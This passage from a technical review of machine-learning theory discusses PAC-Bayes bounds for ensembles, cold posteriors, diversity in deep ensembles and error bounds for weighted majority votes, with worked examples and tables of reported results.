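A class can also contain a good model that training does not find. Sommer and colleagues trained 16 vision transformers whose average loss was 0.71 nats higher than their ensemble's, so the trained networks were far from correct, even if the architecture could represent a better model. Hauptvogel and Igel expect the members of a Bayesian ensemble to make similar predictions even at finite n. This is plausible, but it does not follow from the concentration theorem, which has little bearing on networks with more weights than training examples.

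*Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors* cites a 1975 result by Aitchison that Bayesian predictions are optimal if the model and the prior are correct.

### Two examples of forecasts that are too narrow

In Masegosa's first example, the data follow y = 1 + x plus normal noise, and the model assumes too little noise, with a variance of 1. The paper gives the true variance as 5, but its scores are consistent only with a standard deviation of 5. He fits the intercept and slope to 100 examples with a standard normal prior and scores the predictions on 10,000 new ones. The second example uses a sine curve and a network of 20 hidden units, trained on 10,000 examples, and the true noise has a standard deviation of about 10. Masegosa then repeats both experiments with the correct noise level.

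The table gives the test log losses. MAP is the single parameter setting with the highest posterior density. The Bayesian row uses the exact posterior for the misspecified line and a variational approximation elsewhere. The last row is the expected loss of the true distribution.

| Method | Line, wrong noise | Line, right noise | Network, wrong noise | Network, right noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
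| MAP | 14.25 | 1.43 | 50.44 | 1.41 |
| Bayesian | 13.09 | 1.41 | 50.15 | 1.42 |
| Second-order, normal ρ | 10.56 | 1.42 | 36.60 | 1.45 |
| Sharpened second-order, normal ρ | 7.89 | 1.41 | 25.23 | 1.44 |
| Second-order ensemble | not given | not given | 38.95 | 2.51 |
| Sharpened second-order ensemble | not given | not given | 15.91 | 2.56 |
| True distribution | 3.03 | 1.42 | 3.72 | 1.42 |

When the assumed noise variance is wrong, the Bayesian posterior barely improves on a single model, while the second-order objectives improve on it a great deal but still fall far short of the best possible score. A loss of 7.89 is about what the correct line would get with an assumed noise variance of 1.9, when the true variance is 25.

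These gains come from an objective that differs from the bound in Masegosa's theorem. The theorem takes p_max over the whole class, so the argument from the temperature example applies to the straight line too, and the diversity term would be too weak to create the spread. For regression, his algorithm instead takes the maximum over the two members drawn at each training step, plus a small margin, and the ensemble version takes it over the ensemble's own members. This makes the diversity term much larger, but the PAC-Bayes theorem does not cover a maximum that depends on ρ.

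The results with the right noise are mostly reassuring, since the variational versions lose almost nothing, but the two ensembles are more than 1 nat worse than a single network. In theory, the minimiser of the second-order population bound should do as well as the best single model in this case, so unnecessary diversity can make the practical algorithm perform worse.

In the other example, Morningstar and colleagues model a single number x as normal with variance 1 and unknown mean. The true distribution is a 30–70 mixture of two normals, each with standard deviation 2, whose centres are 8 apart. They fit the model with a wide N(0, 9²) prior to five observations and measure the KL divergence from the true distribution to each predictive distribution in bits (one bit is 0.693 nats).

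| Method | Divergence from the truth, bits |
|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 12 |
| Bayesian posterior, five observations | 9.6 |
| Bayesian posterior, unlimited data | 10.0 |
| Ensemble loss on the sample, no KL penalty | 0.5 |
| PAC^m, with the number of draws going to infinity | 0.38 |
| Best possible ρ | 0 |

The Bayesian posterior predicts better after five observations than after infinitely many. With five, its variance is about 0.2, which raises the forecast's variance from 1 to 1.2. With unlimited data this small benefit disappears, and the forecast is a single narrow peak at the mixture's mean, between the mixture's two humps.

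The best possible ρ also has two humps, each with variance 3, and averaging the members' forecasts over it reproduces the truth exactly. But the humps account for little of the difference between the methods, since a single normal distribution with the mixture's mean and variance would be only about 0.26 bits from the truth. Nearly all of the 10 bits come from the assumed variance of 1 being too small. The example therefore shows how badly concentration can do when the members are too narrow, but it is weaker evidence about models that can learn their own noise level.

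Some recent statistical work replaces the Bayesian posterior when prediction is the goal. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* shows that its replacement concentrates on the true model if the class contains it, and otherwise settles on the mixture that predicts best. Such posteriors are harder to compute. *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors* derives an approximation whose density can be evaluated at any point, and illustrates it on problems in spatial statistics, physics and epidemiology.

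### Cold and warm posteriors

Practitioners can change the spread more simply by raising the posterior density to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and renormalising it. T = 1 gives the Bayesian posterior, T < 1 a narrower "cold" one and T > 1 a wider "warm" one. Some methods, usually called tempering, apply the power only to the likelihood, which corresponds to choosing λ = n/T in the first-order bound.

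Wenzel and colleagues reported in 2020 that Bayesian neural networks often predict better with T < 1, which is now called the cold posterior effect. This is awkward for the argument above, because the Bayesian posterior has too little spread in both toy examples, so cooling would make it worse and warming would help. Based on the figures for the example with five observations, a temperature of about 95 would bring the Bayesian forecast within about 0.36 bits of the truth, roughly as close as PAC^m. Choosing that temperature would require knowing the truth or having held-out data. Hauptvogel and Igel suggest that the lack of error cancellation in Bayesian ensembles may explain some observations about cold posteriors. That cannot explain why cooling helps, because cooling reduces the members' diversity further.

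The explicit PAC-Bayes bounds do not predict the effect either. For the capped log loss with 50,000 examples and a KL divergence of 1,000, the best λ in the linear bound is about 2,900, which corresponds to a temperature of 17. The Hoeffding penalty in this bound is a worst case, and bounds that are tighter when the training loss is low allow a larger λ.

One explanation is that the model assumes too much noise. Image datasets are often filtered and have their labels cleaned, so the labels may be less random than the standard likelihood allows. The thesis *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that misspecification produces the effect only when the Bayesian posterior underfits, meaning that it fits the data less well than it could. It also shows that posteriors with T < 1 are ordinary Bayesian posteriors for another combination of prior and likelihood. In the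 temperature example, raising the likelihood to the power 1/T gives the same posterior as assuming a noise variance of T, so cooling is a way to correct a model that assumes too much noise.

The approximation used to compute the posterior can also cause the effect, even if the model is right. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) studies the common approximation that treats the weights as independent. In a linear model with two weights, a standard normal prior and a noise variance of 1, ten training inputs all equal to (1, 1) determine the sum of the weights well and their difference not at all. For a new input (1, 1), the exact posterior variance of the prediction is 2/21 (0.095), but the independent approximation gives 2/11 (0.182). Cooling to T = 0.52 corrects this. For an input (1, −1), unlike anything in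 the training data, the exact variance is 2 and the approximation still gives 0.182, so the correct temperature is 11.

Odgers and colleagues prove that in linear regression with this kind of prior, the approximation never underestimates the average predictive variance on inputs distributed like the training data. A cold posterior therefore helps on familiar inputs and a warm one on unfamiliar inputs, which they confirm in regression experiments. The proof does not extend to deep networks, though the same mechanism may well operate in them.

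Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) make the most direct comparison so far in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*. They trained networks on the image datasets MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, using seven approximate inference methods, four families of prior and temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷. They left out data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) because Izmailov and colleagues had traced much of the cold posterior effect to it in 2021. The results depended heavily on the inference method and hardly at all on the family of prior. The effect was strong for the two methods that treat weights as independent, but weak or absent for particle methods. The particle methods often matched or beat ordinary training, while the independent-weight methods did worst even at their best temperatures.

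This supports the view that much of the effect comes from poor approximations. However, earlier work by Fortuin and colleagues, which used a more computationally intensive sampling method, found that heavy-tailed priors reduce the effect. Cheng and colleagues kept the priors' scales fixed and chose training settings by validation accuracy, not log loss.

The effect also appears outside image classification. *Priors Matter* (2025) found that lower temperatures went with better performance in Bayesian Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, on a set of small video games. It also cites a proof that, under conditions including a large sample, tempering does not change predictive performance. This fits the concentration argument, since a fixed temperature only rescales a variance that shrinks like 1/n. Temperature can therefore matter a lot at a given sample size, but it does not repair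 misspecification in the limit unless T grows with n. Cheng and colleagues' experiments stop at T = 1, so they cannot show whether any of their networks would have gained from the extra spread that the toy examples need.

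## Diversity on training data and on test data

The rain and temperature examples favoured mixing members that disagree, and the second-order bound subtracts a diversity term. These results alone do not show that training the members of an ensemble to disagree will help. At a fixed average member loss, a larger Jensen gap means a lower ensemble loss by definition, but a training method that raises diversity may also raise the average member loss. Experiments are needed to test whether the ensemble still improves, and whether diversity on the training data, the only kind that enters the bound, indicates diversity on new data.

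### Diversity at a fixed average loss

The identity holds for the Jensen gap but not for the variance that the second-order bound uses in its place. Suppose we score two ensembles, A and B, with two members each, on two test examples. A's members give the true label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 on the first example, and both give it 0.07 on the second. B's members both give it 0.671 on the first example, and give it 0.14 and 0.035 on the second. The average member loss is 1.529 nats for both ensembles. With p_max = 1, the diversity term is 0.010 for A and 0.0007 for B, yet A has the higher ensemble loss, at 1.508 against 1.418. At equal average member loss, a larger diversity term therefore lowers the bound but does not necessarily lower the ensemble loss.

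Holding the average member loss fixed is also a strong condition. The bias–variance–diversity decomposition of Wood and colleagues shows what it involves. It averages over the randomness of training and splits the average member loss into bias, the error of a member's typical prediction, and variance, the scatter of its predictions from one training run to the next. For squared loss and an outcome without noise,

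expected ensemble loss = average squared bias + average variance − diversity,

where diversity is the expected variance of the members' predictions around their mean. The version for log loss, described earlier, applies to a geometric mean of the members' probabilities and not to the plain average that deep ensembles use.

Suppose two members each predict a temperature with a bias of 1 degree and a variance of 4, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The diversity is 1 and the ensemble's expected loss is 1 + 4 − 1 = 4. If the errors become independent, the diversity rises to 2 and the loss falls to 3. If each member's variance then doubles to 8, the diversity doubles to 4, but the loss rises to 5. With M independent members, diversity cancels a fraction 1 − 1/M of the variance, so making the members noisier always raises the loss. Diversity helps if it comes from less correlated errors,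 but we can't tell from a diversity score alone where it came from.

### Networks that fit their training data

Networks that fit their training data almost perfectly have little diversity on it. If two members give the true label of a training example probabilities of 0.999 and 0.99, the variance of these probabilities is 0.00002 and the diversity term with p_max = 1 is 0.00001 nats. If the same two members give the true label of a test example probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the term is 0.020 nats, about 2,000 times larger.

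The term therefore has almost no influence on training. In the second-order objective, it changes, by p − p̄, how strongly training pushes up each member's probability. For the pair at 0.999 and 0.99, the change is less than half a percent, compared with 18% for the member at 0.9 in the other pair. Ortega and colleagues conclude that minimising the bound directly becomes useless for interpolating networks. They also note that deep ensembles generalise well despite having almost no diversity on their training data. This is possible because networks with different random starts can agree on the training set and disagree elsewhere. Ortega and colleagues prove that the population diversity is positive whenever two members predict differently on an input that can occur (for log loss, they must also differ on a label that can occur there), but the result does not give the size of the diversity.

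This weakens the second-order bound as an explanation of why deep ensembles work. If the average training loss and the empirical diversity are both close to zero, only the KL, confidence and moment terms remain. Five networks that disagree widely on new data then get nearly the same bound as five copies of one network.

Ortega and colleagues tested this with ensembles of four members on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used LeNet5, a small network that does not interpolate these datasets, and ResNet20, which does or nearly does. For each, they compared independent training with joint training on the second-order objective, with five random seeds. They also trained small regression networks to predict wine quality.

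On test data, the upper bound on the ensemble's log loss was fairly tight, and more diverse ensembles had a larger gap between the average member loss and the ensemble loss. Every independently trained classification ensemble was diverse enough to guarantee that it would beat its best member, and each one did. The inequality between population quantities therefore describes real ensembles reasonably well.

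The objective did less well as a training method. It produced more diverse and better ensembles for LeNet5 and the wine networks. For ResNet20, diversity hardly rose, and the ensembles performed about as well as ordinary ones or worse. The training loss and training diversity of ResNet20 were also much smaller than those of LeNet5, as the argument predicts. But LeNet5 and ResNet20 differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate interpolation as the cause. LeNet5 ensembles also got worse as Ortega and colleagues increased their size from two members to five, which remains unexplained.

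### Encouraging diversity in small and large networks

Encouraging diversity more strongly might work where the bound's own diversity term is too weak. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) tested this on a much larger scale in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, training 574 ensembles across six architectures on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ImageNet. Each ensemble had four members, or three on ImageNet. The small networks were ResNet 8 and LeNet, and the large ones included ResNet 18 and DenseNet.

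Abe and colleagues added one of four diversity measures to the training loss, with an adjustable strength that could reward or penalise disagreement. One measure, taken from Ortega and colleagues, was a variance of the members' probabilities for the true label and is closely related to the PAC-Bayes diversity term. Another was the Jensen gap, and the remaining two used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares whole predicted distributions. They compared each ensemble's test accuracy with that of ordinary ensembles and counted a difference only if it exceeded two standard errors.

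| Change to training | Networks | Cases | Better | No clear change | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encourage diversity | Small | 86 | 73% | 13% | 14% |
| Encourage diversity | Large | 134 | 10% | 29% | 61% |
| Discourage diversity | Small | 82 | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| Discourage diversity | Large | 155 | 24% | 50% | 26% |

The contrast is sharpest for the variance measure. Rewarding variance improved the small networks in all 20 cases and harmed the large ones in 25 of 35. For ResNet 18 on CIFAR-10, test log loss followed the same pattern as accuracy, and Abe and colleagues got the lowest log loss from an ensemble they had trained to be less diverse.

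These percentages count training settings, including several strengths of the same method. Choosing the strength on validation data would avoid many of the harmful settings, so "61% worse" overstates the risk of trying the method carefully. But the low rate of improvement suggests that careful tuning would not help much.

The ImageNet experiment used the Jensen gap with three ResNet 18 members. Subtracting a fraction of the gap from the average member loss gives a weighted average of the members' loss and the ensemble's loss, with that fraction as the weight on the ensemble's loss.

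| Weight on average member loss | Weight on ensemble loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 70.16% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 71.10% |
| 1 | 0 (ordinary training) | 71.49% |
| 1.1 | −0.1 (diversity penalised) | 71.37% |

Moving the training loss closer to the quantity we want to be low on test data reduced test accuracy. Abe and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat these runs, so the difference between the last two rows may be noise. The 1.3-percentage-point drop in the first row agrees with the CIFAR results.

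Unlike the bound-based objective on ResNet20, these methods raised diversity on test data, roughly in proportion to their strength. In large networks, however, the average member loss rose by more than diversity did. Abe and colleagues attribute this to the many predictions that large networks already get right with high confidence. Suppose four members each give the true label probability 0.99, so the ensemble loss is 0.010 nats and the Jensen gap is zero. The members can hardly disagree unless one lowers its probability. If one drops to 0.7, the gap rises to 0.011, but the ensemble loss rises to 0.086. Extra diversity can help only on examples that the ensemble would otherwise get wrong or be unsure about, and those test examples cannot be identified during training.

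They checked this by taking the test images on which encouraging diversity had created the most disagreement and classifying them with an ordinary ensemble, which was mostly right. This was also true of small networks, but small networks make fewer confident, correct predictions, so encouraging diversity can harm fewer of them. For an ensemble of ResNet 50 networks on ImageNet, about 55% of predictions had a confidence above 0.9, and about 95% of those were correct.

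The explanation also predicts that diversity should affect regression differently, because one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. When Abe and colleagues trained large networks on the CIFAR images with squared loss, encouraging diversity improved 12 of 16 ensembles. Label smoothing, which trains classifiers to be less confident, gave weaker support, because it reduced the harm from encouraging diversity but did not remove the downward trend in performance.

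The size of the networks seems to matter, not just their type. On tabular forest-cover data, encouraging diversity harmed fully connected networks with eight layers of 1,024 units at every strength, helped networks with two layers of 32 units, and gave mixed results for sizes in between. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet separate the effect of a member's capacity from that of its accuracy and confidence.

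One hypothesis for why penalising diversity does so little harm in large networks is that it mainly reduces variance. Theory suggests that making an overparameterised network larger does the same, and penalising diversity may act similarly. In the temperature example, this would mean reducing each member's variance, which lowers both the diversity and the loss.

Combining different architectures can also produce diversity without changing the training loss. Abe and colleagues formed mixed ensembles of four similarly performing networks from large pools of trained models, 1,050 for CIFAR-10 and 427 for ImageNet. At a given average member loss, mixed ensembles generally did slightly better than ensembles of one architecture, as the identity implies when their diversity is higher. But the best ensembles consisted of the best individual networks, which made nearly the same predictions. Among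 random forests, which average many decision trees, the most diverse forest was instead the best.

Abe and colleagues produced both patterns by varying the width of random-feature classifiers, which are simple models. As they widened the ensemble members, diversity rose until the members could just fit the training data, then fell, while the ensemble kept improving. Higher diversity can therefore accompany better or worse ensembles, depending on the capacity of the members.

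### Members that cooperate on the training set

Joint training has a further problem, which Jeffares and colleagues named "learner collusion" in a 2023 paper. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (Fredsgaard and Schmidt, 2025) describes it as members increasing their diversity without improving generalisation. For example, suppose the loss is squared error, the true temperature is 21 degrees, and two members predict 21 + c and 21 − c. Their average is exactly right for any c. The average member loss and the diversity are both c², so training on the ensemble's loss does not discourage a large c. The members can therefore learn errors that cancel on the training examples but may not cancel on new ones.

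For squared loss, the second-order PAC-Bayes objective allows ensemble members to make large errors that cancel out on the training data. The average loss minus the diversity is exactly the ensemble's training loss, so only the KL term discourages such errors. Ortega and colleagues note that the objective matches negative correlation learning, which Liu and Yao proposed in 1999. Classification leaves less room for offsetting errors, because the ensemble's log loss on an example can reach zero only if every member gives the true label a probability of 1.

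Rewarding diversity by subtracting more than the whole Jensen gap causes pathological behaviour for any loss, according to a result by Jeffares and colleagues that Abe and colleagues cite. With log loss, suppose one of two members gives the true label probability 0.9 and the other's probability falls towards zero. The ensemble loss never exceeds 0.80, but the gap grows without limit, so an objective that subtracts 1.1 times the gap has no minimum. Jeffares and colleagues also found degenerate solutions in regression and with small networks, where Abe and colleagues had found that encouraging diversity helped. The two findings are compatible, because letting members offset one another's errors can produce either useful cancellation or collusion.

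Abe and colleagues also reviewed earlier methods. Eleven of these trained ensemble members jointly using only the training set, and two of the eleven were reported to be more accurate than ordinary deep ensembles, each by less than 2%. Some of the others were designed for different purposes, such as reducing training compute or resisting adversarial attacks. Papers reported gains more often for methods that could use additional data.

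### Creating diversity on unlabelled data

Additional data could in principle remedy vanishing training diversity, since members need not agree on examples they have not fitted. But the diversity term depends on the probability of the true label, so it cannot be computed on unlabelled data. Pitas and Arbel (2023), in *Something for (almost) nothing*, use random labels instead. For each unlabelled example, they draw as many distinct random labels as there are members and give one to each member. Each member then trains on the labelled data with the true labels and on the unlabelled data with its own random labels. The members train independently, so the compute per example is the same as for an ordinary deep ensemble.

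Suppose there are c classes and K members, with K no larger than c, and every member fits its random labels perfectly. The true label is among the K labels with probability K/c. If it is, one member gives it a probability of 1 and the others give it 0, so the variance is (1/K)(1 − 1/K). If it is not, every member gives it 0 and the variance is zero. The expected diversity term is therefore

(K − 1)/(2cK),

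and one can calculate it without knowing any true labels.

Their PAC-Bayes bound combines this with the training loss. With high probability, the ensemble loss is at most

average training loss − (1 − γ/2) · (diversity on the unlabelled data) + complexity,

where γ lies between 0 and 2 and the complexity part increases with the size of the members' weights. The proof uses two PAC-Bayes theorems, one for the log loss on the labelled data and one for the diversity term on the unlabelled data. The diversity term is an average over pairs of members and its values never exceed 1, so a bound for bounded losses applies to it. The log loss is still unbounded, so the unknown moment term ψ remains and the result is not a certificate.

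The guaranteed benefit is also small. With ten members, the diversity term is at most 0.045 nats for ten classes and 0.0045 for a hundred. With ten members and ten classes, an ensemble that fits the random labels perfectly also gives every label a probability of 0.1 on those examples, the same as uniform guessing. Because the examples come from the same distribution as the test data, a valid bound must account for these poor predictions, which it does through the complexity part.

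The experiments used 1,000 labelled CIFAR images, 5,000 unlabelled ones and ensembles of ten. The table gives the test log loss in nats. The second-order column shows results for Masegosa's ensemble objective, and WideResNet22 is the largest of the three networks.

| Dataset and network | Ordinary ensemble | Second-order objective | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 2.198 | 1.454 | 1.650 |
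| CIFAR-10, two hidden layers | 2.197 | 1.768 | 1.767 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet22 | 1.714 | not given | 1.449 |
| CIFAR-100, LeNet | 9.434 | 4.193 | 4.846 |
| CIFAR-100, two hidden layers | 5.926 | 6.134 | 4.171 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet22 | 7.700 | not given | 4.892 |

Random labels lowered the log loss in all six settings and left accuracy about the same. The second-order objective also lowered the log loss in three of the four settings where Pitas and Arbel tried it, though with somewhat lower accuracy. The Agree to Disagree method adds members one at a time and trains each to disagree with the earlier ones on unlabelled data. It was less accurate than the ordinary ensemble in every setting.

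Uniform guessing has a log loss of 2.303 on CIFAR-10 and 4.605 on CIFAR-100, so the ordinary ensembles' probabilities were barely useful on CIFAR-10 with the two smaller networks and much worse than guessing on CIFAR-100. Improvements of several nats are also far larger than the diversity that the bound guarantees. Pitas and Arbel attribute the improvement to diversity, and the ensemble members' predictions did have less in common. Random labels may also make each member less confident, which would greatly help an overconfident ensemble trained on so few images.

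The advantage shrank as the training set grew towards 40,000 images. With large training sets, Pitas and Arbel saw no notable improvement, and forcing the networks to learn random labels made calibration worse. One can detect this on validation data by comparing against a weight of zero on the random labels, which gives an ordinary ensemble. The method therefore suits small labelled datasets but does not solve the problem for large networks with plenty of data.

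### Diversity and calibration in recent experiments

A simpler approach is to keep the training loss unchanged and tune the ensemble as a whole. Practitioners usually choose settings such as weight decay, a penalty on large weights, by the validation loss of a single network. Fredsgaard and Schmidt instead chose these settings by the validation loss of the ensemble, using four or eight members, on image, graph, tabular and text classification.

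In three of the four tasks, the best weight decay was weaker for the ensemble than for a single network, which lets each member overfit a little more. The gains in test log loss were small, for example from 0.129 to 0.127 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.443 to 0.435 on the graph task. Early stopping, which ends training when validation loss stops improving, mattered more. Stopping all members when the ensemble stopped improving gave a lower error rate and log loss than stopping each one separately. With joint stopping, training lasted longer and the individual members' log loss generally got worse.

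Fredsgaard and Schmidt found no consistent effect of the longer training on diversity, which fell in the tabular task, rose in the text task and barely changed in the other two. They measured diversity as the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the members' average entropy, which does not depend on the true label. The ensemble's log loss, however, equals the members' average log loss minus the Jensen gap, so the gap must have grown wherever the ensemble's loss fell and the members' rose. Whether diversity increased can therefore depend on how it is measured.

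Fredsgaard and Schmidt also tested temperature scaling, which adjusts a network's confidence after training by dividing its raw scores by a constant. Scaling each CIFAR-10 network separately improved the networks' calibration but worsened the ensemble's. Fredsgaard and Schmidt cite Wu and Gales, who showed that averaging calibrated models can produce an underconfident ensemble. For example, if two calibrated members give 0.9 to different labels, the average gives each label at most 0.5, even if one of the members is usually right. Choosing a single temperature for the whole ensemble is safer, although the improvement was modest and the graph network's calibration could get worse.

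Ensembles with almost no diversity perform almost no better than a single model. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) studies BatchEnsemble, a smaller alternative to a deep ensemble in which all members share one large weight matrix and each rescales its rows and columns with its own vectors. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, four members need about 266,000 weights, while four separate matrices would need about 1,049,000. The table compares BatchEnsemble with a single ResNet 18, a deep ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout, which makes several predictions with one network while randomly switching off units. Disagreement is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the members' predictions, and the corrupted images are CIFAR-10 test images at the strongest distortion level.

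| Method | Disagreement, CIFAR-10 | Log loss, CIFAR-10 | Disagreement, corrupted images | Log loss, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | none | 0.237 | none | 2.545 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.002 | 0.230 | 0.008 | 2.357 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.022 | 0.210 | 0.088 | 2.054 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.152 | 0.176 | 1.682 |

Log loss falls as disagreement rises, on both ordinary and corrupted images. On MNIST's handwritten digits, BatchEnsemble's members had nearly identical weights and predictions. Zamyatin and colleagues trained for only 75 epochs (passes through the data), while BatchEnsemble's inventors had reported better results with larger networks and longer training. Zamyatin and colleagues think most of the difference comes from the larger networks.

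These results do not conflict with those of Abe and colleagues. The members of a deep ensemble disagree because they start from separate random initialisations, which does not make the individual members worse. BatchEnsemble loses this disagreement because its members share weights. Gillis and Trappenberg similarly conclude in their survey that the methods whose members settle in different regions of low training loss consistently give the strongest uncertainty estimates.

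## Guarantees for the error rate of a weighted vote

For log loss, the moment term is unknown unless one caps the loss. Counting errors avoids this problem because the loss is then always 0 or 1. Most certificates computed for ensembles therefore bound an error rate, usually that of a weighted vote.

Such a certificate implies little about the test log-likelihood. If an averaged prediction gets the label wrong, it gave the true label a probability of at most 1/2, so its log loss on that example is at least ln 2 = 0.693 nats. The error rate of an ensemble is therefore at most its log loss divided by 0.693, and a bound on log loss also bounds the error rate. But a ten-class ensemble known to err on at most 16.7% of examples, with a loss that never exceeds 6.9 nats, could give the true label a probability barely above 0.1 whenever it is right and 0.001 whenever it is wrong. Its log loss could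 then reach about 3.07 nats, which is worse than uniform guessing. The certificate also applies to the vote, not to the averaged probabilities.

In this section, L(θ) is the error rate of member θ, and L(vote) is the error rate of the vote with weights ρ.

### The factor of 2

For an example (x, y), let W be the total weight of the members that get it wrong. The vote can err only if W is at least 1/2. Markov's inequality limits how often this happens:

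L(vote) ≤ P(W ≥ 1/2) ≤ 2 E[W] = 2 E_ρ[L(θ)].

The mean of W is the average member loss, so doubling any first-order bound on that loss gives a bound on the vote's error rate. Langford and Shawe-Taylor were already calling this result "the folk theorem" in 2002.

The factor of 2 is exact only if the wrong members hold exactly half the weight whenever the vote errs, and none of it otherwise. Leblanc and Germain (2025), in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, make this precise. Let w₁ be the mean of W on examples where the vote is wrong, and w₀ its mean where the vote is right. Then E[W] = w₁ L(vote) + w₀ (1 − L(vote)), and solving for the vote's error gives

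L(vote) = (E_ρ[L(θ)] − w₀) / (w₁ − w₀).

The first-order bound limits the vote's error rate to twice the members' weighted average error rate. The factor of 2 corresponds to the case where the wrong members hold, on average, half the weight when the vote errs (w₁ = 1/2) and none when it is right (w₀ = 0). For five equally weighted members that err independently on 30% of examples, w₁ is 0.64 and w₀ is 0.23, so the vote errs on 16.3% of examples, while the first-order bound is 60%. About two thirds of the members' errors fall on examples that the vote gets right, and the first-order bound counts these errors in full.

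### The tandem loss and the factor of 4

Since W is at least 1/2 exactly when W² is at least 1/4, Markov's inequality also gives L(vote) ≤ 4 E[W²]. On a single example, W² is the probability that two members drawn independently from ρ are both wrong. Averaged over examples, this is the tandem loss of the pair, T(θ, θ'), averaged over pairs:

L(vote) ≤ 4 E_ρ²[T(θ, θ')],

where E_ρ² is the mean over two independent draws from ρ. Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues (2020), in *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote*, introduced this limit. It is the error-rate counterpart of the log-loss bound with the diversity term.

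Despite its larger factor, the second-order limit is lower than the first-order limit when the members' errors overlap little, specifically when the tandem loss is less than half the average member loss. If all members are identical, the tandem loss equals their error rate and the second-order limit is twice the first-order one. If M members each err on a separate 1/M of the examples, the first-order limit is 2/M and the second-order limit is 4/M², while the vote never errs (for M of at least 3).

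With two labels, the tandem loss equals the average member loss minus half the rate at which two members disagree. Disagreement does not depend on the true label, so one can estimate it from unlabelled data. Masegosa and colleagues expect this to help only when the number of unlabelled examples exceeds roughly the square of the number of labelled ones, because estimates of a large quantity such as disagreement converge more slowly than estimates of a small tandem loss.

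### The bound of Masegosa and colleagues

Let T̂(θ, θ') be the fraction of the n examples on which both members err. If one fixes the prior π without those examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every ρ and every a between 0 and 2 satisfy

L(vote) ≤ 4 [ E_ρ²[T̂(θ, θ')] / (1 − a/2) + ( 2·KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / ( a(1 − a/2)n ) ].

The number a corresponds to λ/n in the earlier bounds, but here one may choose it after seeing the data. The proof applies the kl form of the PAC-Bayes bound to the tandem loss, relaxes the result with a refined Pinsker inequality and multiplies by 4. The KL term doubles because the tandem loss is defined on pairs of models. Using the kl form directly gives a slightly tighter bound, but the relaxed version is easier to minimise over ρ.

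The KL term is small if the prior covers only a finite set of trained models. With 120 networks and a uniform prior, it is at most ln 120, or about 4.8 nats, however many weights each network has. The bound holds only if the n examples were not used to train the networks.

Random forests meet this condition without a separate dataset. Each tree trains on a random resample that leaves out about 37% of the examples, so it can be tested on those. The second-order bound tests pairs of trees on examples that neither tree trained on. These are only about 14% of the data, so this bound uses fewer examples than the first-order one. Masegosa and colleagues take n to be the smallest number of such examples over all pairs.

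### Where each bound puts the weight

Suppose three members have error rates of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.12 and never err on the same example.

| Weights | First-order limit | Second-order limit | Vote's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.10 |
| 1/3 each | 0.227 | 0.151 | 0 |
| 0.375, 0.3125, 0.3125 | 0.225 | 0.150 | 0 |

As with the rain forecasters, the first-order limit is linear in the weights, so it is lowest with all the weight on the best member, even though the weights in the other two rows give a vote with no errors. The tandem loss is quadratic in the weights. Pairs of different members contribute nothing here, so it equals the sum of each member's squared weight times its error rate. It is lowest when each member's weight is inversely proportional to its error rate, as in the last row. If we added an exact copy of the best member, the duplicates would gain no extra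 influence, because the tandem loss would depend only on their total weight.

Masegosa and colleagues observed the same behaviour in random forests of 100 trees. Minimising the first-order bound concentrated the weight on a few of the best trees and considerably raised the test error on every dataset. Minimising the tandem bound spread the weight and typically did not raise the test error. But with uniform weights, the first-order bound was usually the tightest, and the tandem bound was tightest on 5 of 16 datasets. A bound that gives a looser guarantee can therefore still be better for choosing weights.

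### The C-bound and its refinement

The tandem limit does not use the average member loss, although one can estimate it from the same data. The C-bound, which Lacasse and colleagues introduced in 2006 and Germain, Lacasse and colleagues developed in 2015, uses both. It applies the Chebyshev–Cantelli inequality, which limits how often a variable exceeds its mean by a given amount in terms of its variance. If the average member loss is below 1/2,

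L(vote) ≤ Var(W) / ( Var(W) + (1/2 − E[W])² ), where Var(W) = E_ρ²[T] − E_ρ[L]².

This is never looser than the second-order limit. The table compares the limits for equally weighted members that err independently on 30% of examples.

| | 5 members | 100 members |
|---|---|---|
| Vote's error | 0.163 | below 0.0001 |
| First-order limit | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Second-order limit | 0.528 | 0.368 |
| C-bound | 0.512 | 0.050 |

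As the number of members grows, the second-order limit stops at 4 × 0.3² = 0.36, while the C-bound goes to zero.

Much of this advantage disappears in practice. The unknown quantities appear in the denominator, so estimating the C-bound from data loosens it, and minimising it over ρ is difficult. Germain, Lacasse and colleagues could minimise it only when there were two labels and the set contained the exact opposite of every member.

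Wu, Masegosa and colleagues (2021), in *Chebyshev-Cantelli PAC-Bayes-Bennett Inequality for the Weighted Majority Vote*, removed the denominator problem by subtracting a number μ below 1/2 before squaring:

L(vote) ≤ ( E_ρ²[T] − 2μ E_ρ[L] + μ² ) / (1/2 − μ)².

Setting μ = 0 gives the second-order limit, and the best μ gives exactly the C-bound. The denominator now contains only μ, a free parameter. For the 100 independent members, the best μ is 0.29.

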